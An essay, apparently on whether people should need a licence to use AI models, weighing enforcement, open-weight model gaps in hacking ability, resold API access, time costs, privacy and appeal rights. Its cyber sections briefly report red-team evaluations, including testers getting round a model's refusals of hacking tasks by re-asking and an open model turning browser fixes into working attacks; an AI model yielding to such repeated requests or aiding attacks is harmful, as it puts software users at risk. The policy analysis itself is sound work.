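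The 90% catch rate is generous. Gun checks search for past offences, and the September 11 pilots and Lubitz would probably have passed such a search. If the check caught only 30% of attackers, the universal licence would still refuse about a million innocent people but would stop 30 attackers instead of 90. People can also evade checks with borrowed or stolen identities.

The true catch rate of an AI check would also be hard to measure. Researchers could study gun permits because Americans commit roughly 21,000 gun homicides a year, enough for a change of a fifth to show up in the statistics. If an AI check prevented one catastrophic attack in ten years, the effect would not show up in a comparison like the one between Connecticut and a statistical estimate of Connecticut without its permit law.

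## Could a licence to use AI be enforced, and what would it cost?

Even a perfect check works only on the people who submit to it. Some people still drive without a valid licence, although American states have had about a century to improve their licensing systems. In 2012, 18% of fatal crashes in the United States (5,557 of 30,800) involved at least one driver without a valid licence, according to NHTSA's *Driver License Compliance Status in Fatal Crashes* (2014). The share had stayed between 17% and 19% since 2008.

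### Driving without a licence

The 18% doesn't show how many deaths better enforcement would prevent. NHTSA counted people who had never held a licence or had lost it, but also people whose licences had expired and motorcyclists who had only a car licence. The crash database doesn't record which of these reasons applied, and the unlicensed driver didn't necessarily cause the crash.

People often keep driving after their licence is taken away. Among drivers in fatal crashes, about half of those without a valid licence had had at least one suspension or revocation in the previous three years, and a fifth had had three or more. Only 9% of those with a valid licence had had any.

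In fatal crashes, 24% of motorcyclists had no valid licence, compared with 13% of car drivers and 3% of drivers of large trucks and buses. NHTSA doesn't explain the difference, but truck and bus companies own the vehicles and have good reason to check a driver's licence before handing over the keys. If that is the reason, a licence works much better when someone other than the operator controls access to the machine, as a company does when it hosts an AI model.

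People who avoid licensing are often hard to hold liable too. In Washington State, 82% of unlicensed drivers in fatal crashes lacked valid liability insurance, according to the Washington Traffic Safety Commission (2026). The American motoring association AAA (2026) reports that 40% of the hit-and-run drivers police identified in fatal crashes had no valid licence. An unlicensed AI user who causes serious damage may likewise be impossible for the victim to find, or unable to pay.

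Some people break a licensing rule because the licensing office doesn't serve them. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2022) found that fatal crashes between May and December 2020 involved 84.3% more drivers with expired licences than earlier trends predicted, and 44.8% more who had never had a licence, according to Streetsblog USA's *Road deaths surged alongside COVID but who died exactly* (2023). Many licensing offices had closed for part of the pandemic, so some of the drivers with expired licences probably couldn't renew them. An AI licence that expired with each new model would depend even more on its issuers keeping up with renewals.

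### How far behind the freely available models are

Someone who wants to avoid an AI licence can download an open-weight model, whereas an unlicensed driver still has to get hold of a car. How much a licence achieves therefore depends on how much worse open-weight models are than the models that require one.

By one measure, the best open-weight model is about three months behind closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each leading open model's score on a general index of ability and counted the days since a publicly available closed model first matched it. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap grows daily until somebody releases a better open model. Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. Raschka notes that AI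 companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

The gap in hacking ability seems to be larger. The research group Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October 2026, in a finding listed on its *Open-weight models* page. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reported a gap of four to seven months that summer, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The two groups use different tests, so the numbers don't show that the gap widened again in the autumn.

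AISI tested the models on short tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. One simulation was a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, got as far on average as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released less than seven months earlier. The simulated network had no active defenders, so it was easier to attack than a well-guarded real one.

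Published tests may overstate the abilities of open models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, which might explain the difference.

Safeguards on some open models do little to prevent misuse. The safety group SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, refused none of the group's hacking or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model, occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but the testers got round this by asking again. AISI estimated that a long run on a simulated network cost $1.19 with DeepSeek's model and about $85 with Claude Opus.

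Most people can't run the largest open models at home, because these models need far more memory than an ordinary computer has. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer's graphics card matched the leading models within a year. So a person with a gaming computer may be up to a year behind, while someone who rents bigger machines is three to seven months behind. The companies that rent out those machines therefore have some control over who can run the largest open models.

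These gaps would matter little for everyday use. A model that was the world's best three months ago can still write a cover letter. A universal licence would therefore have to cover open models to have much effect on people who didn't want to take the exam. Many people would probably comply anyway, because the well-known chatbots are easier to use.

### What attackers use

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI agents. It attributed the low cost of these attacks largely to free hacking software, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). An API lets a customer's software use a hosted model. Illegal resellers open or steal accounts and sell the access to people the provider would turn away.

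Resold access is a more serious problem for a licence than open models are, because the buyer immediately gets the newest model the account can use. The provider can still watch the conversations and close the account, though. The NCSC didn't say how many attackers used each route, so nobody can tell from its report how many of these attacks a licence for hosted models would have prevented.

A larger scheme would also have more leaks to find. If one member in a thousand sold or lent access, a scheme with 100,000 members would have 100 leaks, and one with 1.2 billion would have 1.2 million. Stronger measures are also more practical in a small scheme. Biometric Update reports that OpenAI checks identity documents and signals such as the health of the applicant's device. Anthropic doesn't yet approve products that let an approved firm's customers directly instruct a model with loosened cyber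 safeguards, so the firm has no legal way to resell that access.

The NCSC also found that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and that basic security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The agents are easy to detect, at least for now. A government with a fixed budget might therefore protect a hospital better by paying someone to update its computers than by testing chatbot users.

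### What a few months' delay is worth

Restricting access to the best closed models can still matter if defenders can use the months before open models catch up. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that open models are already so close that such restrictions no longer matter much.

Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in common software, and defenders who get it first repair a fifth of the remaining flaws each month. An attacker with an open model would have about 510 flaws left to exploit after three months, and about 260 after six. The benefit depends on defenders having the model while attackers don't, which is why resold access is so damaging. The example also assumes that new flaws don't keep appearing, and nobody knows whether that is true.

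There are signs that defenders have used the time. By September 2026, software makers had been releasing fixes at record rates since the summer, and officials had not yet seen a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). By early November, large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand in a month, according to a speech by the NCSC's chief executive (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The NCSC reported the marked rise in attacks three weeks after that speech. We would expect this order of events if restricted access had given defenders a head start, but many other things changed in those months.

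A fix can also help attackers, because it shows where the flaw was. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, an open model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes in the browser's code but hadn't yet sent them to users. A head start helps much less if users take weeks to receive and install the update.

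None of this supports the case for an exam. If attackers have to wait six months for an open model, a hospital has time to repair its software, but the delay doesn't make a careless bookkeeper more careful.

### Who could do the checking

| Who checks | What it can control | What it misses | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI provider | Its own hosted models, from the first request | Open-weight models, resold and borrowed accounts | Sets its own rules and may hold users' names alongside their conversations |
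| Cloud company | Rented machines big enough for the largest open models | Home computers, cloud companies abroad | Usually can't tell what a customer runs without looking inside |
| State | Every provider and cloud company on its territory, backed by penalties | Foreign services, private machines unless police search them | Slow, and creates an official list of AI users |

The AI provider is best placed to check users of its own models, because it can refuse a request before any harm occurs and see what an approved user does next.

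Cloud companies already know who pays for their machines, though not always who uses them. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. A similar rule for anyone who rents enough computing power to run a leading open model would force some attackers to use smaller models on their own computers, and so might lengthen a lag of several months towards a year. But customers could avoid the rule by using a cloud company in a country without one. The rule would also apply to ordinary businesses that run open models because, as AISI points out, private hosting sends no data to the model's maker.

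Only the state can search criminal records, punish people who lend their licences, or require every provider to check for a licence. It can't see how people use AI from day to day, so it would have to rely on the companies for that. Responsibility for trucks is divided similarly, with a public authority issuing the licence and the company checking it before handing over the keys. Anthropic already combines two of the three checks. Customers who use its models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft must prove they administer the cloud account before they can apply for looser cyber safeguards.

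### The cost in hours

The proposed AI driver's licence would take each person five to twelve hours. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. If all of them took the course and exam, they would spend 6 billion to 14.4 billion hours in total. At 1,800 working hours a year, that is a year's work for 3.3 million to 8 million people.

This is an upper bound on the time those users would spend studying under the plan. Most of them wouldn't need the licence, because the plan leaves out ordinary chatbots. Many countries wouldn't adopt the plan. Some people would give up AI rather than study, so they would lose its benefits but spend no time on the course. The total also leaves out the benefit to people who would learn something useful from the course.

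The figure omits people who use only other companies' models, the time of examiners and auditors, and any retakes. If people had to renew the licence every year because models had changed, they would spend those hours again each time.

Smaller schemes would take far less time. A half-hour lesson, like the safety test for hobby drone flyers, would take the same 1.2 billion people 600 million hours in total. A twelve-hour course for 100,000 security specialists would take 1.2 million hours, about one five-thousandth of the lowest estimate for the universal licence.

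Whether a course is worth the hours depends heavily on the stakes of what people do with AI, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an ordinary user has a 1% chance each year of causing $1,000 of damage by using AI badly. A course that prevents a fifth of that damage saves an average of $2 a year. If the user's time is worth $10 an hour, even the five-hour version takes 25 years to pay for itself. Now suppose a bookkeeper uses an AI agent to pay a firm's suppliers and has a 2% chance each year of letting through a $100,000 mistake. The same course saves an average of $400 a year, so twelve hours of her time at $30 an hour pays off within a year. Both calculations assume that the course reduces damage by a fifth, which no trial has yet shown.

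### Privacy, papers and wrong refusals

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and debts. A licence would link those conversations to a verified name unless its designers prevented it. Hackers also target the identity documents that applicants submit. In October 2025 Discord, a chat service, said that hackers who had attacked one of its contractors might have seen photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents. According to Biometric Update, OpenAI uses an outside company, Persona, to check the identities of people who want trusted access, so applicants have to trust two firms.

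A state could issue a digital credential that shows the provider only that the user holds a valid licence. This would keep the user's name private, but it would make borrowed licences harder to notice and attackers harder to trace. Traceability is one of the main protections a licence offers against malicious users. A compromise would let a court order the issuer to reveal the name.

Data retention raises a similar conflict for companies in the trusted access schemes. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the records in cloud storage that they control. Until then, a security team that can't let those records leave its own systems has a reason to use an open model instead, so a strict check may drive away some of the most careful users.

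Identity checks also exclude people who have done nothing wrong. The World Bank estimates that roughly 800 million people, many of them children, have no official proof of identity. Most of them probably don't use chatbots yet, but even in Great Britain, a 2021 government survey found that 4% of eligible voters had no photo ID in which they were still recognisable. As the Delhi experiment suggested, a badly run scheme may check documents more strictly than skill, so it could most reliably exclude people who lack documents.

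The test with 20 planted errors would wrongly fail about 4% of careful users, or 48 million people if 1.2 billion careful users took it. Most of them would pass on a second attempt, but so would some careless users. If the licence covered ordinary chatbots, people who failed would also lose access to a source of information for a while, and American courts might reject the whole scheme on free-speech grounds.

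Approval doesn't end the refusals either. Anthropic warns approved security workers that its safeguards may still block work that their tier permits.

### What licensing does to jobs and to safety

Economists have studied the costs of licensing mostly in occupations. In *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, Kleiner and Soltas (2023) compared occupations that some American states license and others don't. They estimated that licensing an occupation raised wages but cut employment by more than a quarter. They also estimated that it reduced the occupation's surplus, the combined net benefit to workers and customers, by about 12%. Workers bore about 70% of that loss, largely because they had to spend time and money on training before they could start.

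Customers were willing to pay more for the work of licensed occupations, which offset about 80% of the higher prices. The estimates come from a model of the labour market and apply to occupations that states disagree about licensing, so they don't show what would happen if states stopped licensing surgeons.

The best-known evidence that licensing can save lives concerns midwives. In *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020) compared American states and cities that introduced midwife licensing at different times between 1900 and 1940, and estimated that it reduced deaths among mothers by about 7%. Other changes at the same time as the laws could account for some of the fall, though the staggered dates make this less likely than in a comparison of one state before and after licensing.

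The two findings are compatible. In 1900, midwives attended about half of American births, many had no formal training, and an infection could kill the mother, so a licence that required basic knowledge and hygiene could do a lot of good. The same entry barrier costs nearly as much in an occupation where the worst mistakes are a nuisance, but it prevents much less harm.

An AI licence would differ from both because people would need it to use a tool, not to enter a trade. Twelve hours is also a small barrier compared with the 1,000 or more hours of training that many American states require of hairdressers. An AI licence of this kind would probably cause much smaller job losses than Kleiner and Soltas found, except among people who couldn't pass it or couldn't prove who they were. If employers came to expect AI skills in most office jobs, those people could be shut out of many occupations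 at once.

Midwife licensing is the more encouraging precedent for narrow uses of AI. A hospital that lets nurses use a model to work out drug doses faces a grave risk, and may be able to teach them the few checks that matter. Nobody has yet identified a simple precaution, like handwashing for midwives, that a general licence could teach.

### Who decides, and who can appeal

By deciding who may use a technology, licensing authorities also affect who can compete. In June 2026 Axios reported that security firms had lobbied Anthropic for two months for access to Claude Mythos Preview before the company extended access to more than 200 companies and governments. Security firms had for decades drawn their advantage from talent, data and infrastructure, and now they also drew it from access to models. Axios also pointed out that selective access let AI companies make money from dangerous abilities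 while keeping them from the public.

Axios didn't report that either company had treated an applicant unfairly. But an AI company could have reasons to favour a large customer or refuse a competitor, and an outsider would find it hard to tell whether it refused a competitor out of self-interest or caution.

Someone who loses a state licence usually has rights that a rejected customer lacks. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the US Supreme Court heard the case of Paul Bell, a clergyman who drove between rural congregations in Georgia. A child had cycled into the side of his car, and because he was uninsured, the state moved to suspend his licence without considering whether he was at fault. The Court ruled that Georgia had to hold a proper hearing first, since a licence may be essential to a person's livelihood. Pilots can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board for a hearing before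 a judge, then to the full board and to a federal court.

Even these rights are limited. A British learner who fails the driving test can ask a court to decide whether the examiner conducted it properly. If the examiner didn't, the court can order a free retest, but it can't turn the fail into a pass.

The constitutional right to a hearing binds only governments, so it doesn't limit Anthropic's discretion over its cyber programme. That discretion has some advantages. A company can cut off an attacker within minutes, and it can keep its reasons secret from people who would use them to write a better application. A security firm that Anthropic turns down can also try OpenAI, whereas a driver whose state revokes his licence can't get a valid one elsewhere. But the strongest tools have only two main providers, so the firm has little choice.

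Licensing decisions can be open to appeal even when they are made quickly or rely on secret evidence. The FAA can ground a dangerous pilot immediately and let him contest the decision afterwards. AI companies could also act first and hear appeals later, and they could let an independent reviewer see the evidence they keep from the applicant. This would cost little for a scheme with thousands of members, but a universal licence would need something closer to a court system.

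Appeals would help foreign users less. According to ICAEW's *The AI cyber wars are hotting up*, BT had just become the first British company to announce it was taking part in Anthropic's Project Glasswing when the US order of June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw the models. A British licence with full rights of appeal would not have restored BT's access, because the US government made the decision.
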